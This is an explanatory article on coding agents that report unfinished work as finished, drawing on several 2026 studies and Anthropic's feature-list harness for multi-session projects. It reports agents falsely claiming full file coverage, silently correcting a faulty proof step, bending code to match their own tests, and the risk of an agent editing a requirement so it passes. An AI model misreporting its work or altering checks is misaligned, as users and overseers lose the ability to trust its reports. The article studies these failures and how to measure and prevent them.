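# Premature completion claims by long-running coding agents across compaction, context resets and handoffs

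## Context windows, compaction, resets and handoffs

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, such as a shell or a file editor, and reading their output in a loop until it returns a closing message. A premature completion claim is a statement by such an agent that a task or project is finished when required work is missing or fails its check. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a project of hours or days produces more text than the window holds. A summary or a set of notes must eventually replace the history, and the agent that continues depends on it for its account of the work so far.

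### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. It calls the model in a loop, supplies tools and prompts, and decides what stays in the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops and control returns to the user when the model responds with a message to the user instead.

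A single message therefore both reports on the work and ends it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the loop as pseudocode, which stops when the model requests no tool and never compares the message with the task. A harness can add such a comparison, but in the basic loop, which Codex shares with Anthropic's Claude Code and most of their rivals, a message claiming completion ends the run even if the work is unfinished.

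The prompt grows at nearly every turn of the loop. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. Steps that lengthened the context added an average of about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Claude Code and about 1,800 in Codex. At that rate, a 200,000-token window fills after about 110 steps, and a million-token window, which Anthropic now supports on most of its recent models, fills after about 550. Half the sessions had no more than 15 tool-driven steps, while the longest one percent had about 1,100 or more.

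A model's reasoning also gets worse as its input grows, an effect known as context rot. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that this pushes harnesses to shorten the history well before it reaches the context window's hard limit.

### One compaction, step by step

Compaction replaces older history with a shorter summary so that the same run can continue. In a hypothetical project, a user asks an agent to build a booking site for a small hotel from a specification file that lists twelve features. When the context window is nearly full, the agent has built five: login, room calendar, booking form, card payment and confirmation e-mails. It has not run the tests for the e-mails. The other seven features exist only in the specification.

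Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, supply a notation for what happens next. P is the fixed prompt, which holds the system instructions and the user's task and which the harness never compresses. Hₜ is the history since the last compaction, Mₜ₋₁ the previous summary (empty the first time round), and Rₜ the latest exchange, one action and its output. A compressor C, usually the same model under a different prompt, writes a new summary:

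Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

The harness then drops Hₜ and Mₜ₋₁ from the context, and the agent continues from P, Mₜ and Rₜ joined end to end.

In the hotel project, P still contains the request to build the site described in the specification file, and R₁ is the last edit to the e-mail template. Everything in between, including the hour in which the agent discovered that the calendar breaks at the end of February, remains in context only as whatever M₁ records. The code and the specification are still on disk and the agent can open them, but nothing in the loop requires it to.

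The contents of M depend on the compressor's instructions. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reproduces a prompt adapted from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Under this prompt, the compressor writes a checkpoint that "another LLM" will use, with headings for the goal, the user's constraints, progress (done and in progress), key decisions and next steps. The confirmation e-mails belong under "in progress". If the compressor files them under "done", M₁ contains an error. The compressor later writes M₂ from M₁ and H₂, without H₁, the part of the history that shows the tests were not run. Unless the agent happens to run those tests in the meantime, the compressor has no evidence of the error, and after two or three rounds the summary lists the e-mails like any other finished feature.

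An error does not always persist in this way. Min and Chen found that when a summary included a decision or open to-do with no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary, that entry reappeared in the next summary only 20.5% of the time. They measured this on tasks in simulated applications, not on coding projects, and the figure excludes entries about finished work, so it is only a rough guide to how long a false completion claim survives.

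Most harnesses keep the full transcript in storage but build each summary on the last one, because that is far cheaper than summarising the whole transcript afresh. Tirmazi and colleagues work through a session with 800,000 tokens of history, where a new 100,000-token summary from Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. The harness would need a new summary for every query.

A summary can also fail because it lacks room for all the information. In a case study, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that only questions of the form "was this item in the list?" would follow. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment traced the error to information lost in compaction. Twelve features fit easily in a summary, so when a summary gets a record of five out of twelve wrong, the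 more likely cause is the instructions in the compressor's prompt or an inference the compressor made.

### What sets compaction off, and how often

Tirmazi and colleagues sort compaction mechanisms into two classes. Selection keeps some existing items, such as the most recent messages, and drops the rest. Generation writes new text. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI rely on generation. Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs, and the open-source agent OpenCode can discard old outputs as well as summarising. The choice of class matters for completion claims because both can drop the record of a failed test, but only generation can introduce a sentence that was never in the history.

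Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent harnesses as it stood in July 2026. Seven of them automatically summarise the context once it passes a threshold. The table lists these seven. The Codex row comes from Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *CTXAgent*, and the rest come from Barbaste and colleagues.

| Harness | When compaction starts | What stays or returns word for word |
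|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13,000 tokens short of the effective window | up to five files, which the harness re-reads |
| Codex | a configured limit, at most 90% of the window | recent user messages, up to a token budget |
| Gemini CLI | half the model's token limit | the latest 30% of the history |
| Mistral Vibe | a configured token count, checked before each turn | earlier user messages |
| OpenCode | the input limit minus a reserve for output | the last two user turns |
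| Pi | 16,384 tokens short of the window | the latest 20,000 tokens |
| Hermes | about half the window, never below 64,000 tokens | the first three messages and a recent stretch |

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) puts the usual compaction trigger at 90 to 95% of the window, but Gemini CLI and Hermes compact earlier than that. In Pi and OpenCode, each summary explicitly depends on the last, because both pass the old summary back to the compressor for merging. OpenCode's prompt sensibly tells the compressor to keep details that are still true and remove stale ones, but the compressor has to do this without the history behind those details.

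In every row, a token count triggers compaction regardless of the state of the work, so compaction may fall between two features or in the middle of one. Claude Code users can compact earlier with a command that takes instructions on what to keep. Busch and colleagues built an agent in which the model decides when to compact, with guidance to do so after finishing a substantial piece of work. Claude Opus 5.5 chose to compact three or four times per session in their mixed coding sessions, while two of the seven models they tried never did.

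Zhu and colleagues estimate that 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction. They inferred compactions from token counts, looking for drops of at least 64,000 tokens in one step that started near the session's peak and did not quickly rebound. The share of sessions with a compaction was 18.4% in Codex and 4.5% in Claude Code, and they attribute the difference to Codex's shorter context. Affected sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the most affected one percent had about 33 or more. The compaction came mid-loop in 86.5% of cases, after a tool result rather than a user message, so the agent had no new input from a person when its history changed.

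The 9.7% figure is surely too low for long projects, because at least half the sessions in the collection consisted of a single request, and a project of several days would be among the longest. The method also misses smaller cuts and cannot detect when someone continues a project in a new session. The sample was 43 developers who used the agents largely for research, and they may not resemble commercial software teams.

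### Resets and handoffs

A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh session whose only record of earlier work is in files and notes. Suppose the hotel project again has five features built, but the user clears the context instead of compacting it. The new session receives P again, but not M₁ or R₁. It has the code and any notes the earlier session left on disk. If those notes read "login, calendar, booking, payment and e-mails in place", they list the five finished features but not the seven missing ones, which the new session discovers only if it opens the specification and compares. Some harness designers therefore keep a feature list, a file that marks every required behaviour as passing or failing.

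Resets can be deliberate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's engineers added them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit.

Compaction and reset overlap. Hermes closes the session at every compaction and opens a linked child session. *You don't need long context* (2026) prompts the model to write a recap, then resets the conversation to the system prompt, the task and that recap. The recap should separate observations from unverified ideas and state whether the model has verified each change, so an accurate recap of the hotel project would list the e-mails as unverified. The useful distinction is when the record is written. In compaction, and in this recap, the model writes it at the cut, while it still has the current context, whereas after a plain reset the new session gets only what an earlier session had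 saved.

A handoff passes unfinished work to another session or model, along with some record of it. Busch and colleagues mention two commercial versions. The coding tool Amp replaces compaction with a "handoff" that the model writes, and Cline lets the model propose a new task that carries over a summary. In the hotel project, the first agent might write, for a different model, "Booking flow complete, tests green. Next: cancellations." That note could be entirely true, but the second model did not write the code and, depending on the tool, may never see the original request. It would then have only the note from which to judge the size of the project. It could build cancellations, find all the tests passing, and report that the site is finished when only six of its twelve features exist.

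### Premature completion claims and their neighbours

If the booking site has five of its twelve features and the agent finishes with "The booking site is complete and all tests pass," that is a premature completion claim. The part about tests may be true if nobody has written tests for the seven missing features.

In an early stop, by contrast, the agent ends its work before the work is finished, whether or not it claims to have finished. An agent that builds the fifth of twelve features and ends with "I have added confirmation e-mails" has stopped early but claimed nothing false. An agent may also stop sooner than the user would like but report its progress accurately ("five of twelve features built, e-mails untested, seven to go"). Counting only unfinished projects lumps these cases together. To separate them, a study needs both the agent's closing message and a verifier, meaning a test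 or program outside the agent's control that decides whether the work is correct.

A model lies deliberately about completion only if it has the information that features are missing and states the opposite in order to mislead. An agent that repeats a wrong "done" from M₂ is not doing this, since its claim agrees with the only record in its context. Intent is also hard to judge from logs, because Claude Code and Codex both store the model's reasoning in encrypted form, as Zhu and colleagues note. The term "premature completion claim" therefore covers both mistakes and lies.

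Premature completion claims can arise in several ways. An agent that inherits five working features and a short note may mistake those features for the whole project. A model may wrap up early because it expects to run out of context, a tendency practitioners call context anxiety. A summary may present tentative work, such as an untested e-mail feature, as settled. An agent may also overclaim while its entire history is still in the context window, in which case memory loss cannot be the cause.

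## How often agents report unfinished work as finished

Agents sometimes claim completion prematurely even with their history intact, so a study has to find a higher rate than this baseline to show that compaction or a handoff causes such claims. Several studies from 2026 report baseline figures, though they count different things.

### An agent building on its own code

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces 69 tasks that resemble long software projects. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, called steps, on a single codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it release by release to Lua 5.5. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and its own verifier, which the agent cannot see. A step counts as passed only if the agent's work passes every check, and most verifiers also re-test work from earlier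 steps.

The next step starts from the code the agent left behind, even if the previous step failed. Most tasks also include an instruction to keep a handoff note alongside the code. The protocol doesn't specify whether the earlier conversation carries over, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of memory loss from other causes of failure.

Each of nine models attempted every task four times, and 65% of all steps failed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed the whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts. Zeng and colleagues then sampled 2,157 steps and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the agent's final report on each, without telling it which model had written the report or whether the step had passed. A second round of labels on 209 steps matched the first 94.5% of the time.

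In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, the agent stopped early but accurately reported specific problems. Another 19% ended without a final report, and in the remaining 3% the agent gave the time budget as its reason for stopping.

Few agents were short of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models the median failed step had 77 to 93 minutes left. When the same model attempted the same step, passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

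The 52% includes some reports that the agent could not have known were wrong. In 113 of the 574 steps, the agent has to make existing code faster, and the step fails unless the speedup beats that of the benchmark's own solution. The agent can't see this threshold, which is in the hidden verifier. In 88% of the failures on these steps, the code produced correct output and missed only the threshold. An agent could triple the speed of a function, report the job done and still fail the step, though its report would hardly be misleading.

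### What a completion report is worth

Agents also gave a "clean report", one that claims completion and names no shortcoming, in 73% of the steps that passed. The table applies these rates to 1,000 steps.

| | Step failed | Step passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 338 | 256 | 594 |
| Any other ending | 312 | 94 | 406 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The chance that a step failed, given a clean report, is then:

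P(failed | clean) = (0.65 × 0.52) / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 0.338 / 0.594 ≈ 57%

The best estimate before reading the report was 65%. A clean report lowers it by only eight points, while any other ending raises it to about 77%.

A clean report is stronger evidence of success when it comes from a model that usually admits its failures. The chance of failure falls from 43% to 26% when Claude Opus 5.5 gives a clean report, and from 51% to 38% when Claude Fable 5.1 does. For Grok 4.7, it falls only from 86% to 82%. Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

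Now suppose that a fresh session takes over after one of these steps, reads a clean report and treats the step as settled. On the pooled figures, it would be wrong more often than right. It would also be likely to fail next, because agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of that gap exists because some tasks are hard throughout and because verifiers re-test old behaviour. But a successor can repair earlier work, and it has little reason to look for faults in a step it believes is finished. (Zeng and colleagues labelled the final reports, not the handoff notes, which may have been more or less candid.)

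The share of failures that agents report as successes differs widely between settings. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that agents in simulated customer service claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The telecom figure may be lower because the simulated customer could check the result independently, although the tasks differed in other ways too. Coding agents that operated everyday apps claimed success in 75.8% of the failed tasks for which they recorded an explicit status. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

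### Claims that contradict the agent's own record

An agent that reports success but fails a hidden test may have been honestly mistaken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this ambiguity by comparing each report with what the agent had done, regardless of whether the result was correct. They asked agents to review collections of at least 100 files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to write a one-page brief that included how they had scoped the review. They leniently counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of any tool call.

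Even so, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

Forgetting is unlikely to explain why agents falsely claimed to have read every file. The files in the largest scenario would have filled 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, and those in the other four scenarios would have filled at most 27%. In those four, when the agent wrote the brief, its context should still have included the tool calls showing exactly which files it had opened.

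Some agents had a partial excuse because they delegated reading to subagents (separate model calls with their own context windows) and relied on their reports, a small-scale form of handoff. But GPT-5.6-luna did not delegate in the main experiment. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues ran 600 reviews with delegation prohibited and 600 with it required. Requiring delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 but raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. A lead agent may not know what its subagents skipped.

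Agents also made false claims about files they had opened. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the step in corrected form without flagging the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line.

Each collection contained planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file.

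Smyth and colleagues establish that agents overclaim even with contrary evidence in front of them, but the rates they found do not carry over to coding in general. They used only five scenarios, which they designed to be demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tested file review rather than software building.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to finish their work, but they did not test this. They point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and then trained against the problem. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

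### Tests that share the agent's mistake

Many agents check their work before calling it finished, but often with a test they wrote themselves. Such a test follows the agent's own reading of the request, so it passes even if the agent has misread the request. In a mail-server task, Zeng and colleagues saw Qwen 3.8 Max reverse the order of a command's arguments to match its own test, although the standard giving the correct order was in its workspace. Public tests can also mislead agents. Claude Fable 5.1's web-page layout engine passed every public test but still sized floating elements wrongly. The public tests covered floating elements twice, compared with 22 times in the hidden tests.

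Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied the consequences over 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request opened a fresh conversation, in effect a context reset, on the code that the previous request had left. The agent received the new request and the repository, but was not told whether the earlier work had passed.

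Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of failing the hidden tests. For all but one of the models, the most common fault was breaking something the request had not asked the agent to change, which an agent that tests only its new feature will not notice. When models reviewed finished code, they correctly judged whether an implementation was correct 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

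The ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. This comparison exaggerates the decline because failures compound over a chain. If each of 20 independent requests had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Agents got through 39% of chains without a miss or broken test, about what compounding alone would produce. The 51% is higher because it also includes chains that the agent had repaired by the end.

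The controlled comparisons are more informative. When hidden tests had confirmed all the earlier work, agents building on their own code completed 91 to 96% of next requests, nearly as many as when they built on the developers' code. When their own code contained an undetected mistake, they failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than they failed the same request on the developers' code. The agents had no memory of earlier requests in either case, so the difference came from the mistake. A reset appears to do little harm when the code is sound and the new request is self-contained. Resets are riskier in the hotel project from the previous section, because a new session there also has to work out which features are still missing.

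The two benchmarks give very different baselines. In BOBA, a new mistake went uncaught in only 3 to 6% of requests. In Multi-step SWE, agents failed about 34% of all steps (0.65 × 0.52) while reporting no problems. BOBA's requests come from short runs of commits, while a first step in Multi-step SWE can require tens of thousands of lines of code. Task size and difficulty probably account for much of the difference, so a study of memory loss needs a baseline measured on its own tasks.

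### Reports in everyday development

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, which, unlike benchmarks, include a developer who reads the agent's report. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 of them. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes. This figure is a share of episodes, not sessions, and it excludes false claims that developers missed or silently fixed.

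In one session, a developer asked the agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had done a full review and that "10/10 tasks" were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database had no "extra_ips" column. The request was the first message of the session, and the agent listed a documentation checklist among the things it had reviewed, so it may have trusted a record from earlier work. It may also have checked badly. Tang and colleagues labelled the cause as impossible to determine, a category that accounts for about 48% of their cause labels on misreporting episodes.

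The model that assigned causes attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to context loss, meaning the agent failed to carry earlier information forward. This suggests that visible forgetting is a minor cause of friction with developers, but the evidence is weak. The model agreed with human experts on causes only 72% of the time, and a false "done" in a summary may not look like forgetting in a chat log.

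In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled reports directly instead of relying on developers' objections. They took at most one report per session from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and compared each with the agent's earlier actions. Of 435 reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Not all of these were premature completion claims, since the figure also covers errors such as a wrong file count.

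Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Many contained a good deal of truth. For example, one agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the requested update never arrived. Sorting out such a claim took a median of three further user messages and a mean of 4.3.

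The evidence against most of the false claims already existed when the agent wrote its report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work before it and guidance on common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. But GPT-6 Astra could search the stored record, whereas an agent whose history had been compacted would have had only a summary of the older part of that history.

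None of these six studies separates sessions with compaction from sessions without it in its main results, but a rough limit on compaction's effect is possible for everyday use. If compaction is as common in SWE-chat as in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected (9.7%), it could account for at most 9.7 of the 37.24 percentage points, even if every compacted session produced an unfaithful report. This limit does not cover fresh sessions that continued earlier work from notes, and it would not hold for projects of several days.

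## Anthropic's feature list for multi-session projects

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) describes a harness for projects that outlast one context window. In the main example, Claude had to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Claude started each new session with a fresh context and read a feature list to find out what remained to be done.

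### Two ways the clone went wrong

Anthropic first ran Claude in a loop on the Claude Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, with a one-line request for a claude.ai clone. The SDK can compact the history when the context window fills up, but Anthropic reports that even a model as strong as Opus 4.5 would not produce a production-quality web app this way.

Sometimes the agent tried to build the whole app in one go and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, the agent found half-written code with no documentation, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic app to run again. Compaction did not prevent this, because the summary didn't always pass on clear instructions.

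The other failure happened after several features were already working. An agent starting a new session would "look around, see that progress had been made, and declare the job done". This is a premature completion claim about a whole project, and it can happen even if every note on disk is accurate.

This happens because a new session has no complete list of the features the project requires. It can find out which features exist by reading and running the code, but in this project the requirements existed only as a short request that left out details such as whether the clone needs a choice of colour themes. The session has to estimate the requirements, and its most detailed evidence is the code, which shows only what has been built. If it infers the requirements from the code, its estimate will closely match the existing features, and almost any app that runs will look finished.

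Anthropic doesn't use this notation, but its remedy addresses the same problem by having the first session write down R before there is any code that a later session could mistake for the whole project. The remedy matters most when the request is vague. The hotel project from the first section already has a specification with twelve features, so a new session only needs to open it. A talk at AI Engineer's 2026 European developer conference presents the pattern as a way to handle requests such as "build a Slack clone", which come with no specification.

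Memory loss probably contributes to the second failure, since an agent with its full history might still have an early plan in context. But the post doesn't compare fresh sessions with an uninterrupted one, so it gives no estimate of how much memory loss contributes.

### What the first session leaves on disk

The remedy divides the work between an "initializer agent", which runs once, and a "coding agent", which runs in every later session. The two have the same system prompt, tools and harness, and differ only in their opening user prompt.

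The initializer prepares four records for later sessions. One is the git history. Git is a version-control program that saves versions of the code, called commits, and can restore earlier ones.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `init.sh` | commands that start the app on a development server | whether the app works once it is running |
| `claude-progress.txt` | a log of what agents have done | what remains, and whether the log is right |
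| git history | each committed change, with a message | whether the changed code works |
| feature list | every planned feature, with test steps and a pass mark | whether the list is complete and the marks are right |

Only the feature list describes work that nobody has started, the part missing from the hotel project's notes in the first section.

The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 entries. The initializer marked all of them as failing, including the simplest, such as opening a chat and getting a reply. An agent in a later session that finds 40 entries passing can therefore tell that more than 160 remain, without deciding for itself what a chat website should do.

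The length of the feature list depends on how many features the prompt asks for, so it isn't an independent measure of the project's size. The prompt in the post's example code asks for 200 features, and the code's instructions suggest 20 to 50 for a quicker demonstration. *autonomous-coding*, a software package derived from that code, offers templates for an online shop and a task manager, and its instructions also specify 200 test cases for the first session. A model given a fixed number may pad the list for a small app or leave out features of a large one.

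Features missing from the list are hard to add later, because the harness's instructions allow coding agents to change only the pass marks. If the initializer left cancellations out of the hotel site's list, every later session would work towards a site without them, and a final report that all features pass would match the list even though the site was incomplete. A person could catch the omission by reading the list before coding starts, a step the post does not include, and this would take far less time than reviewing a finished app.

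### One entry from failing to passing

The entry that Anthropic prints as a sample covers the New Chat button. It has a category, a one-line description, five steps for testing the button in the app, and a field called `passes` with the value `false`. A hypothetical entry for the hotel site in the same format could look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A guest can cancel a booking",
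  "steps": [
    "Open an existing booking",
    "Click 'Cancel booking'",
    "Confirm the cancellation",
    "Check that the booking status is 'Cancelled'",
    "Check that the room is free again in the calendar"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Suppose the sixth coding session takes on this entry. Under Anthropic's routine, it first runs `pwd` to print the current directory, the only one where it may edit files. It then reads the git log and the progress file to learn what recent sessions did. Next it opens the feature list and picks the most important entry that still fails, here the cancellation.

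Before writing any code, the agent starts the app with `init.sh` and tests its basic functions. In the claude.ai clone, that meant opening a new chat, sending a message and receiving an answer. On the hotel site, it could mean making a booking. If the booking fails, the agent fixes the problem before adding a feature, since building on a broken app would probably make things worse.

The agent then builds only the cancellation feature. Anthropic found that limiting the agent to one feature at a time was critical to stopping it from attempting too much.

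Without instructions on how to test, Claude would run unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, or send requests to the server from the command line. It could still miss that the feature didn't work for a person using the app. The harness therefore prompts the agent to test in a browser as a user would, through an automation tool called Puppeteer. In the hotel example, the agent works through the five steps and finds at the last one that the calendar still blocks the room. It fixes the code, repeats all five steps, and only then changes `false` to `true`.

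Finally, the agent commits its code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file. The session should end in what Anthropic calls a "clean state", with no major bugs and code orderly enough for another developer to start a new feature right away. If the agent breaks the code in a later session, it can use git to restore this version.

The seventh session looks for the next feature marked `false`, so it doesn't need to decide whether the hotel site is finished. The harness has turned an open-ended instruction to continue into a series of self-contained requests. The BOBA experiments in the previous section give this approach some indirect support, because a fresh start did little harm there when the earlier code was sound. But hidden tests had confirmed that code, whereas Anthropic's harness relies on the agent's own tests.

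The procedure is slow. The instructions for the example code allow 5 to 15 minutes per coding session, so 200 sessions with one feature each would take 17 to 50 hours.

### Why the list is a JSON file

After some experimentation, Anthropic chose JSON for the feature list because Claude was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file. JSON stores data in named fields, as in the entry above. Markdown is ordinary text with light formatting, and a feature list in Markdown would probably be a checklist.

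The post gives no counts for this comparison and doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a model marks a JSON entry as passing by changing one word in a rigid structure, whereas a Markdown checklist resembles notes, which a model may rewrite while updating them.

An agent that rewrites an entry can change the requirement to suit the code. If it can't get the calendar to release the room, for example, it could delete the fifth step of the cancellation entry. The entry would then pass, and an agent in a later session wouldn't see that anything was missing unless it searched the git history. The prompt therefore instructs coding agents to edit only the `passes` field. It also includes a strongly worded warning that removing or editing tests is unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features.

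The post describes this rule only as an instruction to the model. A harness could enforce it with a short program that compares the list before and after each session and rejects any change outside the `passes` fields. JSON makes this comparison easy. The check would protect the wording of the requirements, but it wouldn't verify that the agent had good reason to change a `false` to `true`.

### The agent marks its own work

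The agent that builds a feature also tests it and decides when to mark it as passing. It can mark a feature too early, which Anthropic lists as a separate failure and addresses by telling the agent to test carefully first. The feature list thus replaces one judgement about whether the project is complete with about 200 judgements about individual features, any of which can also be wrong.

Small error rates add up over a list of this length. As an illustration, assume that all 200 entries end up marked as passing and that each mark is wrong with an independent probability of 2%. Then:

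Expected number of false marks = 200 × 0.02 = 4

P(every mark is correct) = 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

A closing message that all 200 features work would be false more than 98% of the time, even though each mark is 98% reliable. For the whole list to have an even chance of being true, the error rate per entry would have to fall to about 0.35%. The hotel site's list has twelve entries, so with a 2% error rate it would be entirely true about 78% of the time.

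The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual rate for this harness. At 3%, the low end of the rate of uncaught mistakes in BOBA, the list would contain six false marks on average and would have none about 0.2% of the time. However, the agents in BOBA did not have Anthropic's testing routine.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Anthropic reports that Claude could not see a browser's built-in alert windows through Puppeteer, and that features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. If the hotel site used such a window to ask guests to confirm a cancellation, the agent might mark the entry as passing after an incomplete test, and make the same mistake with every other feature that used one.

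This clustering leaves the expected number of false marks at four but makes a perfect list more likely. In the extreme case, there would be a 2% chance that all 200 marks are wrong and a 98% chance that none are. A real project would fall between this and the independent case.

If an agent wrongly marks an entry as passing, agents in later sessions have little reason to recheck it, because they choose their work from the failing entries and the test at the start of each session covers only basic functions. A user's spot check could easily miss the error too. If 4 of 200 passing marks are wrong and the user retests 20 of those entries at random, the chance of missing all four is about 65%.

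Correct marks can also go out of date. A later session may break the cancellation feature while changing the calendar, and faults like this were common in BOBA. The rule allows an agent to set an entry back to `false`, but the agent must retest the feature to know that it should.

Even if the agent marks some features incorrectly, the list could greatly reduce the unfinished work behind a false completion claim. A site with 4 broken features out of 200 is much closer to finished than one with half its features missing. Reducing false marks probably requires a separate evaluator, as in Anthropic's later three-agent harness, or a check whose result the working agent cannot set itself.

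### Reported results and admitted limits

Anthropic's post contains no measured comparison of its harness with a simpler one. It doesn't report how many times the engineers ran the project, how often the agent declared the job done in a late session with or without the list, or how many of the 200-odd features worked at the end. It describes the benefit of browser testing as dramatic and states that the start-up routine saves tokens, but gives no figure for either.

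The post is good evidence that both failures occur, since the engineers watched them happen, but much weaker evidence that the feature list prevents the second. The harness introduced the list together with the progress file, the limit of one feature at a time, the start-up test and the browser tests. If the clone came out better, any of these could be the reason. For example, the start-up test forces each session to run the app, and an agent that finds a bug right away may be less likely to declare the job done.

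Anthropic's later *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) is consistent with this but inconclusive. It reports that this harness and a separate effort to improve Claude's visual designs raised performance "well above baseline" before both hit a ceiling. This is the developers' assessment of their own work, and it covers overall performance, which may improve while completion reports stay as unreliable as before.

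The 2025 post describes other limits besides the invisible alert windows. Anthropic had not determined whether one general-purpose agent works better than a team with specialists for testing, quality assurance and code clean-up. It had tuned the harness for web apps and expected some of the lessons to carry over to scientific research or financial modelling, but had not tried either. The post also describes steady progress across many context windows as an open problem, although the news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic believed it had solved the problem for its SDK.

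Another limitation is the age of the models. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic warns that a harness encodes assumptions about what Claude cannot do on its own, and that these can become outdated as models improve. A newer model might write its own list of requirements without prompting, or be slower to declare a project done. An honest record is still needed, though, because even the model that most readily admitted its failures in Multi-step SWE did not always do so.

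### Feature list against progress file

A direct test would compare a harness that has a feature list with one that has only a progress file. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) suggests that such tests are rare at best. Zaninotto audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications on harnesses for coding agents. He concluded in September 2026 that about the only proper measurement anyone had made was a comparison of eight complete harnesses running the same model on the same 25 tasks. Their success rates ranged from 68 to 88%.

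That comparison doesn't measure the effect of feature lists in particular, and its five-task gap between the best and worst harness, 22 against 17, could be due to luck. If all eight harnesses had a 78% chance of success on every task and attempted each task once, the best and worst would differ by about six tasks on average through luck alone. The real effect of luck is probably smaller, because some tasks are easy or hard for every harness, but 25 tasks are still too few to rank eight designs with confidence.

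The conference talk and the derived package show that developers found the design worth teaching and copying, but neither is a replication. A replication would have to run the harness on new projects and use a verifier to check the finished apps against their feature lists.

A useful trial would give the same model the same project under three conditions: a progress file alone, a progress file with a fixed list of requirements, and a progress file with a list that also marks which requirements pass. Comparing the second condition with the other two would show whether most of the benefit comes from defining the whole project, as the analysis of R and B suggests, or whether the marks also help. All three groups should have the same browser tests and start-up routine. The trial would need to record how often the model declares an unfinished project complete and, in the third group, how many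 requirements are falsely marked as passing.

The agent time they need may be one reason such trials are rare. Suppose half of the projects with only a progress file end in a premature completion claim, and a feature list halves that share. Researchers would then need about 55 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 200 features per project, at the session lengths above, those 110 projects would take roughly 1,800 to 5,500 hours of agent time. Projects with 20 features would take a tenth of that time and still involve about 20 handoffs each.

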